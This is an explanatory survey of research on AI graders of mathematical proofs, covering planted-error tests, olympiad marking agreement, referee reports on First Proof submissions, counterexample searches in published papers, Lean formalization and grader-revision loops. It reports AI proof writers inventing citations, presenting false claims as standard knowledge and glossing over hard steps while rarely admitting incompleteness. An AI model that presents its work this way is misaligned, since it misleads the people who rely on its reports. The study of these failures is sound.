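In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made much simpler changes. They took 720 solutions that reached the correct answer to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to make altered copies of each. Three graders judged every copy three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows how often the graders accepted the reasoning.

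| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The two larger graders reacted strongly to a wrong final answer but showed no measurable reaction to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. They penalized a wrong answer less when it appeared throughout the solution, although that version contains more false statements. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these graders mostly check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

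The 93% and 98% in the second row are not false acceptance rates for broken proofs, because nobody checked by hand whether later steps in these long chains of thought used the changed number. An error in a side calculation may not affect the rest of the solution. Still, some of the changes must have mattered, and the graders' acceptance rates stayed the same.

Other experiments with planted errors also found that graders notice an error more easily than they locate it. Taşaltı and colleagues report this result from Mittal and Arike (2026), who planted errors in PRM800K solutions. In *C2-Faith* (2026), all three graders noticed the planted step in 79.8% of cases. But they located the step less often than they noticed an error, even when an answer up to two steps away counted as correct.

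### Altered olympiad proofs

Most proofs have no final answer for a grader to rely on. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 altered solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each, the team started with a reference solution, chose a target mark at random and introduced errors that should reduce the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12). Two experts marked all 48 solutions independently, then agreed on a final mark for each.

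The study's main measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement expected by chance. It squares each difference, so a difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the experts give four proofs 0, 1, 3 and 4 points, and a grader gives them 2, 3, 5 and 6. Every mark is 2 points too high, so the average squared difference is 4. If someone shuffled the grader's marks at random among the proofs, the average squared difference would be 9. Kappa is therefore $1 - 4/9$, or about 0.56, even though the grader ranked the proofs perfectly and the correlation is 1. In general,

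$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{d^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + b^2},$$

where $d^2$ is the average squared difference, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks, and $b$ is the difference between their averages.

The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, no grader reached 0.70, a threshold that Ospanov and colleagues take from guidance on automated scoring in education. The best result was 0.69, from the average of 16 marks by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the reference and scheme, the best was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini. The table shows majority votes over 16 marks for ten of the graders. "Excess" is how many points too high the marks were on average.

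| Grader | Kappa, with both | Excess | Kappa, with neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | +0.63 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.42 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 0.52 | +1.23 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
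| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

With the reference and scheme, every grader except DeepSeek-V4-Flash over-marked, Kimi-K2.5 by about two points out of seven. Without them, most graders under-marked. (An appendix to the paper describes this shift the other way round, but its tables and worked cases agree with the signs given here.)

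The experts' kappa of 0.76 may be too low. Their marks had a correlation of 0.89, a root-mean-square difference of 1.09 points and almost the same average. The graders' results imply that the final expert marks have a standard deviation of about 2.3. If each expert's own marks were spread that widely, kappa would be about 0.89, so the gap between graders and experts may be larger than it looks.

The sample is also very small. If kappa varies from sample to sample about as much as a correlation does, the 95% interval around 0.65 for 48 proofs runs from about 0.45 to 0.79. The proofs also aren't fully independent, because there are eight per problem on average. The results are therefore not enough to show that any of the better graders is below 0.70, or to rank them reliably. The evidence for a gap between experts and weaker graders such as Kimi-K2.5 is much stronger. The problems had been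 public for months before the newer models came out, so some graders may have seen the official solutions. The graders include none of the strongest systems of late 2026.

### When the marking scheme makes grading worse

GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi-K2.5 and the small model Qwen3-8B all had a lower kappa when given the reference and marking scheme than without them. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to weaker models looking for text that resembles each item in the scheme without checking whether an earlier error has undermined that text.

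One example is Problem 6, about sharing a circle of cupcakes. The altered solution wrongly links people to single cupcakes instead of segments of the circle, then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, to this construction. The experts gave it 0. Without the scheme, Kimi-K2.5 listed six major faults and gave an average of 0.69 points. With it, Kimi-K2.5 called the construction "viable" and gave full marks in all 16 attempts. GPT-5 mini still identified the construction as wrong when given the scheme, but awarded points for the steps that depended on it, and its average rose from 0.75 to 5.62. The team picked these cases because the gaps were unusually large, so they don't show how common the problem is.

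The paper describes this as a weakness of smaller models, but Kimi-K2.5 is a very large one. The result also depends on the measure. When GPT-5 mini had the reference and scheme, its correlation with the experts over single attempts rose from 0.46 to 0.52, but its kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.42. So the extra material helped it rank the proofs but made it grade them too generously.

The prompt's wording probably isn't the main cause of the over-marking, because Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B graded about as generously with the ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader prompts as with the study's usual prompt.

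### Sixteen votes, or eight arguments

Repeating the same check helped little. With the reference and scheme, a majority vote over 16 marks raised kappa by only about 5%, in relative terms, over a single mark. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 marks agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. Voting can remove random errors, but not an error the model makes every time. In one solution to Problem 5, Gemini identified an off-by-one index, treated it as a typo and gave 7 points in all 16 attempts, while the experts gave 5.

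This was not a strong test of voting, however, because the team ran the graders at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. With more varied attempts, the disagreements between them might have been more useful, as they were for gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify.

Ospanov and colleagues propose a procedure called MABGrader that gets variety from the prompts instead. The model writes eight arguments, each defending one of the possible marks from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair each argument is, from 1 to 5. There are 16 ratings in total. The first eight go to one argument each, and for every later rating the procedure picks the mark $g$ with the largest value of

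$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is that argument's average rating so far on a scale from 0 to 1, $N_g$ is how often the judge has rated it, and $t$ is the number of the current round. The first term favours arguments that have done well and the second favours those with few ratings. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

Gemini 3 Pro's majority vote for the cupcake solution was 6, but MABGrader gave it 0. The argument for 0 was that applying a valid theorem to a broken construction earns no points. A score of 6 could be defended only by claiming that the solution corrected its own mistake, which it didn't.

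Part of the benefit could come simply from giving lower marks, especially because MABGrader resolves ties in favour of the lower mark. As a rough check, the middle column below uses the formula for kappa to show what kappa would be after subtracting each grader's average excess from all of its marks.

| Grader | Majority of 16 | Average excess subtracted | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
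| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

MABGrader seems to have done more than correct for leniency in Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B. For Kimi-K2.5, it did worse than simply subtracting points would have, although choosing how many to subtract would require expert marks. It made little difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already strict.

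The rule for distributing the ratings mainly saves computation. When Qwen3.5-27B rated every argument five times, 40 ratings in all, kappa was 0.56, almost the same as with the 16 ratings of the full procedure. The team chose $c$ by comparing results on the same 48 solutions, so the scores may be slightly too high. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a new theorem doesn't have.

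### Planted errors compared with natural ones

GPT-5 has graded both the natural flawed proofs that Ma and colleagues collected and proofs with deliberately planted errors. Giving it a reference solution and marking scheme reduced its average error by more than a third on the natural proofs, but only from 1.66 points to 1.51 on the altered ones. These materials also made it less generous on the natural proofs, whereas on the altered ones it went from 0.60 points too harsh to 0.96 points too generous.

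This may be because each altered proof comes from a reference solution, so a grader that has the reference will find that most of the proof matches it. A model's own failed proof is less likely to resemble the reference so closely. If this explanation is right, planted errors exaggerate how much a reference solution encourages over-marking. The explanation is tentative because the problems and prompts also differed between the two studies.

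Smaller models had much more trouble with the altered proofs. Qwen3.5-27B, given the reference and scheme but run without its reasoning mode, had a kappa of 0.80 on the natural proofs and 0.36 on the altered ones. Kappa tends to be higher when the true marks vary more, but the root-mean-square error was also higher on the altered proofs, at 2.98 points compared with 1.81 on the natural ones.

Training on planted errors can still help with natural ones. Ospanov and colleagues trained two models on solutions with planted errors and tested them on the natural proofs. With the reference and scheme, kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and from 0.80 to 0.81 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Without them, kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.53 for the smaller model and fell from 0.49 to 0.48 for the larger. The training also reduced over-marking in all four cases, so the models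 may have learned mainly to be stricter.

Training on planted errors seems to help less when a model has to correct itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that such training failed to produce self-correction, and distinguishes planted errors from the trained model's own errors in multiplication and Sudoku.

Researchers can also ask a model to prove a false statement. The model then makes its own errors, but any proof it presents must be flawed, so a grader that accepts one is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes two such problems at university level. In one, about minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight), one direction of the claimed equivalence was false. Several models invented properties of graphs to prove it anyway. GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false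 but then presented a proof of a different false claim. In the other problem, from abstract algebra, o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute the statement but still concluded that it was true. However, a grader could reject proofs like these by finding a counterexample to the statement, so they don't necessarily test whether it can find a faulty step.

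## Checking university and research mathematics

Olympiad graders can often work from an official solution, and most olympiad proofs rely on a small set of familiar theorems. University mathematics uses many more theorems, and a proof of a new result usually has no reference solution. It may also depend on results from other papers, which a grader has to find, read and compare with how the proof uses them.

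Experts also need more time to check proofs at this level. Howlett (2026) says in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that refereeing a typical proof takes six months or more. In February 2026, the mathematicians behind First Proof published ten problems from their own research and invited people to try AI systems on them. According to Harvard FAS, they soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

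### University proofs

*QEDBENCH*, the source of the two false statements described above, has 272 problems from ten fields at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models each wrote proofs for them, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing mark of 0.9 or more.

Some of the errors would be easy to overlook. In one algorithms problem, for example, models assumed a graph was finite so that their induction would end, although the problem allowed infinite graphs.

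Seven models then marked the same proofs, using marking schemes that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The table shows three of the models.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs failed | Share of passed proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% |

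The whole-number percentages follow from the published ones because a grader's pass rate equals $sp + (1-s)(1-q)$, where $s = 0.677$ is the share of correct proofs, and $p$ and $q$ are again the grader's accuracies on correct and flawed proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because some of its wrong passes were offset by wrong fails. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was slightly further from the experts', but it made fewer errors of both kinds. A pass from Llama 4 Maverick was very weak evidence that a proof was correct, since 73% of the proofs it passed were correct, compared with 68% of all the proofs.

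Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.14 lower than the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 lower. But DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.20 too high in its most lenient field.

The team suggests that graders reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and that in complex analysis they penalize authors for skipping routine steps that experts allow them to skip. The quality of the proofs probably also explains part of the pattern. Models wrote much weaker proofs in combinatorics than in complex analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, while the best models got close to full marks in complex analysis. A grader can't over-mark a perfect proof, so the same grader will look more generous in a field with more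 flawed proofs.

The team gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, stricter marking scheme that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its marks barely changed, which suggests that it mostly did not apply the new rule. The correlation between its marks and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67, but the experts had not used the stricter scheme, so there was no reason to expect better agreement.

### What referees found in research proofs

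First Proof's second round was much more controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times. They produced 39 submissions. Two or three specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then gave it one of four grades.

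The lowest passing grade was "minor revisions", one step above "major revisions". A proof with an error got "minor revisions" if the referee would trust a competent mathematician's repair without checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof got at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

The editors decided that 5 submissions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 deserved rejection. So 22 of the 39 failed, and only about five of those 22 included an acknowledgement that they were incomplete.

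The referees often found that a submission treated routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. Such a proof can mislead a grader that judges it by how many of its steps are sound. In a problem about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence), ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material, then handled the crucial step with a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" and citations to important but irrelevant works.

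Several other failures depended on what a cited paper actually contains:

- For a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers. The paper contains no such theorem.
- In a problem about weighted sums of random variables, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas that their sources don't contain. Referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas.
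- For a stochastic equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, that is, outside a set of probability zero. This removed the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

In at least 12 submissions, referees flagged citations that were wrong, were invented or did not support the claim. The harnesses had tried to check their citations, so some of these errors had passed an automated check.

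Experts didn't always agree on how serious a gap was. Another submission on the matroid problem relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but debated whether the submission needed major revisions or deserved rejection. Both grades count as fails, so this disagreement didn't affect the pass rate. Other disagreements were close to the pass mark, so Howlett reports the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

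The best systems were much stronger by the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil harness solved nine of ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

Wrong answers could now earn negative marks, while a blank submission or an admitted partial result earned zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the penalty accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof, and warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Anthropic's Siege abstained on five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*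 (2026).

How far a grader's pass can be trusted also depends on how often the proof writer is correct. With GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on the university proofs, about 96% of the proofs a grader passed would be correct if nine in ten of those it graded were correct, as with ProofCouncil. None of the proofs it passed would be correct if every proof were wrong, as with Humanize.

### Claims presented as background knowledge

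Checking citations can't catch a false claim that has no citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) distinguished four kinds of failure in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, using the problem authors' comments on First Proof's first round. A model might invent a source, assert an essential claim as if it were common knowledge, solve an easier problem than the one it was given, or complete each part of an argument without showing that the parts fit together.

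The second kind, which they call premise smuggling, was the most common in their own test. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the problems, and all eight failed. Every proof relied on at least one unjustified claim, but none contained a citation that they could confirm as fabricated. One proof stated that two probability measures were equivalent, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there. The claim is false in three dimensions, and the problem was designed to test that point.

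Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then built a detector that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a small model whether each marked an unsupported claim. All five of its confirmed flags were right, but it found the problem in only four of the eight proofs. The other four used a real theorem or a valid calculation outside the conditions where it holds, without any such phrase. To catch this kind of error, a grader has to compare the theorem's conditions with the objects in the proof.

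The sample is tiny, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker than the systems First Proof tested. Invented sources were a bigger problem in the first round itself, so the balance between the two kinds of failure may depend on the model or the problems chosen.

### Requiring support for every step

In June 2026, Sun tested a grader that has to justify every step before it can accept a proof. The test used 21 AI-written proofs for problems from First Proof's first round. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

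The grader is an agent, a model that works in a loop with files and web search. It proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the proof into small steps and marks each one "open".
2. It picks the most critical open step and writes out the reasoning in more detail. It lists separately what the step takes from the proof itself, which outside results it uses and which trivial facts it needs.
3. It records every outside result in a ledger, with the exact statement used. Each entry needs a proof or a precise source, and the agent has to confirm that the result applies here.
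4. It marks the step "verified" only if the detailed argument is complete and every outside result has support. If the step is too large, the agent splits it.
5. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can state a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a misapplied theorem. It then investigates whether the fault is real or a quibble about wording, and reopens the step if it is a quibble.

The agent accepts a proof only if it has verified every step. It rejects a proof after confirming a flaw, or after five consecutive attempts without progress. It therefore rejects a proof with a step it can neither support nor refute, whereas a grader that only looks for errors would probably accept that step.

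In the flawed proof about primes, the agent would have to write out why $N$ has a prime factor with remainder 1. It could find the counterexample $21 = 3 \times 7$ and mark the step flawed, or find no reason and leave the step open. It is also instructed not to replace the step with a different argument, so it could not repair the proof by changing $N$.

Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods. The table gives averages over three runs. An invalid proof counts as caught only if the grader also identified a faulty step.

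| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 |

The three simpler methods repeatedly accepted one invalid proof that looked rigorous but contained false mathematics. They also rejected valid proofs over standard notational conventions.

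The agent rejected three valid proofs, all because of unstated conventions. One concerned a subgroup of a Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in this area assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't require it. The agent would not make this assumption, but it accepted the proof when Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which could be zero under the stated definition.

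The agent and the sentence-by-sentence check each got 18 of the 21 proofs right. The agent caught one more invalid proof but rejected one more valid one. That trade is worth making when correct proofs are rare, but a difference of one proof is weak evidence that the ledger caused it. The agent accepted none of the 10 invalid proofs, but the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate still extends to about 31%, and running the same proofs three times doesn't make the sample larger.

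The sources of the proofs may have helped all the graders as well. A proof-writing system called Aletheia wrote 9 of the 11 valid proofs but only 1 of the 10 invalid ones, so a grader could do well by favoring its style. The problems were also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof material, but found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included related material. The simple prompt may also work well, and this test doesn't show which explanation is right.

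### How many known errors graders miss

Barkallah and colleagues measured missed errors on larger samples. They collected 100 mathematics preprints from arXiv whose authors had later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors. For one paper, the author had withdrawn the proof of a lemma and no longer knew whether the main result was true. The grader received the original version of each paper and had to list where its errors were.

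GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs, though it had caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify with the same number of runs. Rewriting each paper as separate modules before checking it led to more errors found and fewer false alarms than checking it whole, but the team describes both methods as missing roughly 40%. Each method also flagged several places per paper that the authors had not corrected. Some of these may be real errors that nobody had announced, so the true false-alarm rate is unknown.

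The team also made a smaller test from 16 submissions to First Proof's second round on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of the submissions were flawed, with 24 separate errors in total. This time the grader had to explain each error as well as locate it. GPT-5.5, with web search and high reasoning effort, found 54% of the errors in a single check of the whole proof and 66% when it checked modules separately, a difference of about three errors.

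Further runs raised the modular method's figure to 71% but barely improved the whole-proof method. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have missed mostly the same errors each time, whereas repeated checks by a smaller model on Hard2Verify often found new ones. These results don't show whether different models miss the same errors as each other.

These figures are not false acceptance rates, because a flawed submission had almost two known errors on average and a grader needs to find only one to reject it. The team also left out the submissions on which referees disagreed, which may be the hardest to judge. The scoring relied heavily on GPT-5.5, which extracted the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched them.

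### Errors in published papers

By autumn 2026, mathematicians were reporting that newer models found real errors in their own and other people's papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician in Guadalajara, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of the findings were counterexamples to stated theorems.

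One of the papers was his own. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the paper's proof of Theorem 17 described certain maps incorrectly, though according to its output the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had independently noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarizes a much larger search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples, and the team had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

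| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intent but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The major errors were in 39 of the earlier papers and 2 of the later ones. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He also suggests that recent papers contain more AI-written arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to find.

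The counts alone can't settle which explanation is right. If $e$ is the share of papers with a major error and $d$ is the share of those errors that the model finds, the share of papers it reports is

$$f = e \times d.$$

Here $f$ fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. That could mean papers had a quarter as many major errors, the model found a quarter as large a share of them, or some mixture of the two. The later figure is imprecise, because 2 papers out of 137 gives a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5%.

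For the same reason, counting the errors a grader finds doesn't show how many it misses. The model reported major errors in 39 of the earlier papers. If 50 of those papers had one, it missed 11 (22%), but if 200 did, it missed 161 (about 80%). To tell which is closer, someone would have to find the errors independently, as happened with Barkallah and colleagues' 100 papers, whose authors found the errors themselves. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found none.

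A search for counterexamples also can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem. The flawed proof about primes would pass, because there are infinitely many such primes.

These reports are still good evidence that current models can be useful reviewers. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which model checkers found expert-confirmed errors in published papers but also raised many false alarms. Five confirmed flags out of five is more encouraging, although the sample is too small to give a precise rate. Castillo-Ramirez says he can check a specific counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A model that raises a few false alarms can therefore still save a lot of time, as long as nobody treats a lack of flags as proof that the paper is correct.

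### What formal checking settles

Lean checks every inference in a formalization, so it rules out the errors that graders missed in First Proof's submissions, including invented theorems and results used outside their conditions. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* argues that mathematicians who report results obtained with language models have a responsibility to provide such a formalization.

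Formal verification is becoming practical even for difficult research. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains formal versions of theorems from 50 papers in one of the field's leading journals. By 2 October 2026, a system from the company Axiom Math had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of them.

But people still have to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem. The team behind the Annals dataset wrote its 50 statements by hand and reviewed them. It then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes, and checked their findings manually. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

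The models were useful as graders here too, since they caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The team has found no further mistakes since releasing the corrected statements. Mismatches are also common elsewhere. The FormalConjectures collection has 3,604 statements and has accepted 511 corrections of this kind.

An incorrect definition can make a statement easier to prove than the intended one, or even true when the original is false. A valid Lean proof is then little evidence for the original theorem. Shortly after OpenAI released mathematical results in October 2026, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

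A failed formal check is also much weaker evidence than a successful one. The translation into Lean may have gone wrong, or the software may have failed to justify a sound step. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. In a set of 137 proofs, the system seldom passed a wrong or incomplete one, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

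The same problem affects training data for graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean's verdicts to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language, and tries to remove failures that came only from the formalization. But in an audit of 30 steps from one class of supposed mathematical errors, 13 were sound.

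## Graders inside systems that write and revise proofs

In most of the tests so far, a grader marked a finished proof and the test ended there. But many proof-writing systems use a grader's criticisms to write the next draft and its verdict to decide when to stop.

A well-known example is the system that Huang and Yang published in July 2025, which reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luong and colleagues later tested it and describe the loop:

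1. Gemini writes a proof.
2. Gemini then acts as the grader, checks the proof and lists any faults.
3. If it finds a fault, it revises the proof, and the count of passed checks goes back to zero.
4. Once a proof has passed five checks in a row, the system returns it.
5. A run ends without a proof after ten failed checks in a row, or after 30 rounds.

In the test, the system could make up to 100 such runs in parallel, until at least one of them returned a proof.

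### Cognitive wells

Dang and colleagues describe two ways a loop of grading and revision can fail. In a *cognitive plateau*, the grader keeps finding faults that the writer can't fix. In a *cognitive well*, revision converges on a wrong proof that the grader passes because it overlooks the fatal error or treats it as minor.

Repeated revision can itself lead a grader to accept a flawed proof. Each revision removes faults that the grader noticed, so the faults that remain are increasingly ones it doesn't notice. Suppose a grader objects that step 3 of the flawed proof about primes gives no reason why $N$ has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The writer might add, "If every prime factor left remainder 3, then so would $N$." That is false, since $3 \times 7 = 21$ leaves remainder 1, but a grader that only checked whether a reason was given might pass the step.

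The main evidence for cognitive wells comes from the test by Luong and colleagues. On 28 of the 30 hard problems in their proof-writing benchmark, the Huang and Yang system returned a proof that had passed its own grader five times. Most of these proofs were wrong. Experts gave the system 24.8% of the available marks, about 52 of 210, so at most 7 of the 28 proofs can have earned full marks. Dang and colleagues found that the wording of the grader's instructions contributed to the false acceptances.

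Their partial replication was much less dramatic. Running the full system was too expensive, so they examined a single run on each of the 30 problems and graded the results with ProofAutoGrader. The system returned 15 proofs and stopped without a proof on the other 15 problems. ProofAutoGrader gave full marks to 14 of the proofs and 0 to one.

Part of the difference must come from the number of runs, because a single run can give up on a hard problem, while 100 runs continue until a proof passes. ProofAutoGrader probably also missed some errors, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge. It gave full marks to 14 proofs from single runs, but given the experts' total, at most seven proofs from the whole system could have earned full marks.

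Dang and colleagues then had the system's grader check the one wrong proof another 20 times. The proof passed only 6 of those checks, although it had earlier passed five in a row.

### Selection and repeated errors

A system can accept a wrong proof because it tries many drafts and keeps the first one the grader passes, or because the grader makes the same mistake each time it checks that proof. Extra checks help much more against the first cause than the second, so the two need different remedies.

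Suppose a grader passes a flawed proof with probability $f$, the system requires $k$ passes in a row, and the writer produces $n$ flawed proofs. If all the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one flawed proof gets through is

$$1-(1-f^k)^n.$$

The strict grader that Dang and colleagues built accepted 17.2% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench. If its verdicts are independent and it checks each of 20 flawed proofs once, the probability that it accepts at least one is $1-0.828^{20}$, or about 98%. If each proof must pass three checks, the probability of accepting a given flawed proof is $0.172^3$, or about 0.5%, and the probability of accepting at least one of the 20 falls to about 10%. So if a system with this grader regularly returned wrong proofs after 20 attempts, despite requiring three passes, the verdicts would probably not be independent.

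An average of 17.2% could come from a grader that passes every flawed proof 17.2% of the time, or from one that always passes the same 17.2% of flawed proofs and always rejects the others. With the second grader, three checks would be no better than one, and the chance that at least one of 20 flawed attempts passes would stay at 98%.

Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that real graders can be close to the second kind. Their trained grader passed 23.0% of flawed university-level proofs in a single check, and 15.0% passed all eight of eight checks. If the verdicts had been independent, almost none would have passed all eight ($0.23^8$ is less than 0.001%). Of the correct proofs, 81.4% passed a single check and 79.4% passed all eight, whereas independent verdicts would have given about 19%. The grader therefore mostly repeated its verdict on a given proof, whether or not that verdict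 was right.

The Huang and Yang results are harder to interpret because the system could make far more than 20 attempts. The one wrong proof that Dang and colleagues rechecked passed 30% of the time. If every draft were flawed and passed each check independently with that probability, a run would return a wrong proof about 4% of the time, and at least one of 100 runs would do so about 99% of the time. Selection alone could then explain a wrong proof on nearly every problem that the system couldn't solve. But 30% is probably too high for a typical draft, since this proof was noticed because it had passed. At a rate of 17.2%, the chance of getting at least one wrong proof in 100 runs would be only about 23%, and repeated errors would have to explain much of the rest.

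### Why a less accurate grader worked better

On IMO-GradingBench, the strict grader matched the experts' four quality categories much less often than ProofAutoGrader did. Dang and colleagues also gave the strict grader three of their system's attempts at the same problem, which made it more accurate and more lenient. The table gives the error rates of all three graders. The last two columns are a rough calculation for a loop that requires three passes, assuming one draft in ten is correct and verdicts are independent.

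| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct | Drafts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 90% | 22 |
| Strict grader with sample attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 81% | 11 |
| ProofAutoGrader | 31.7% | 6.2% | 74% | 9 |

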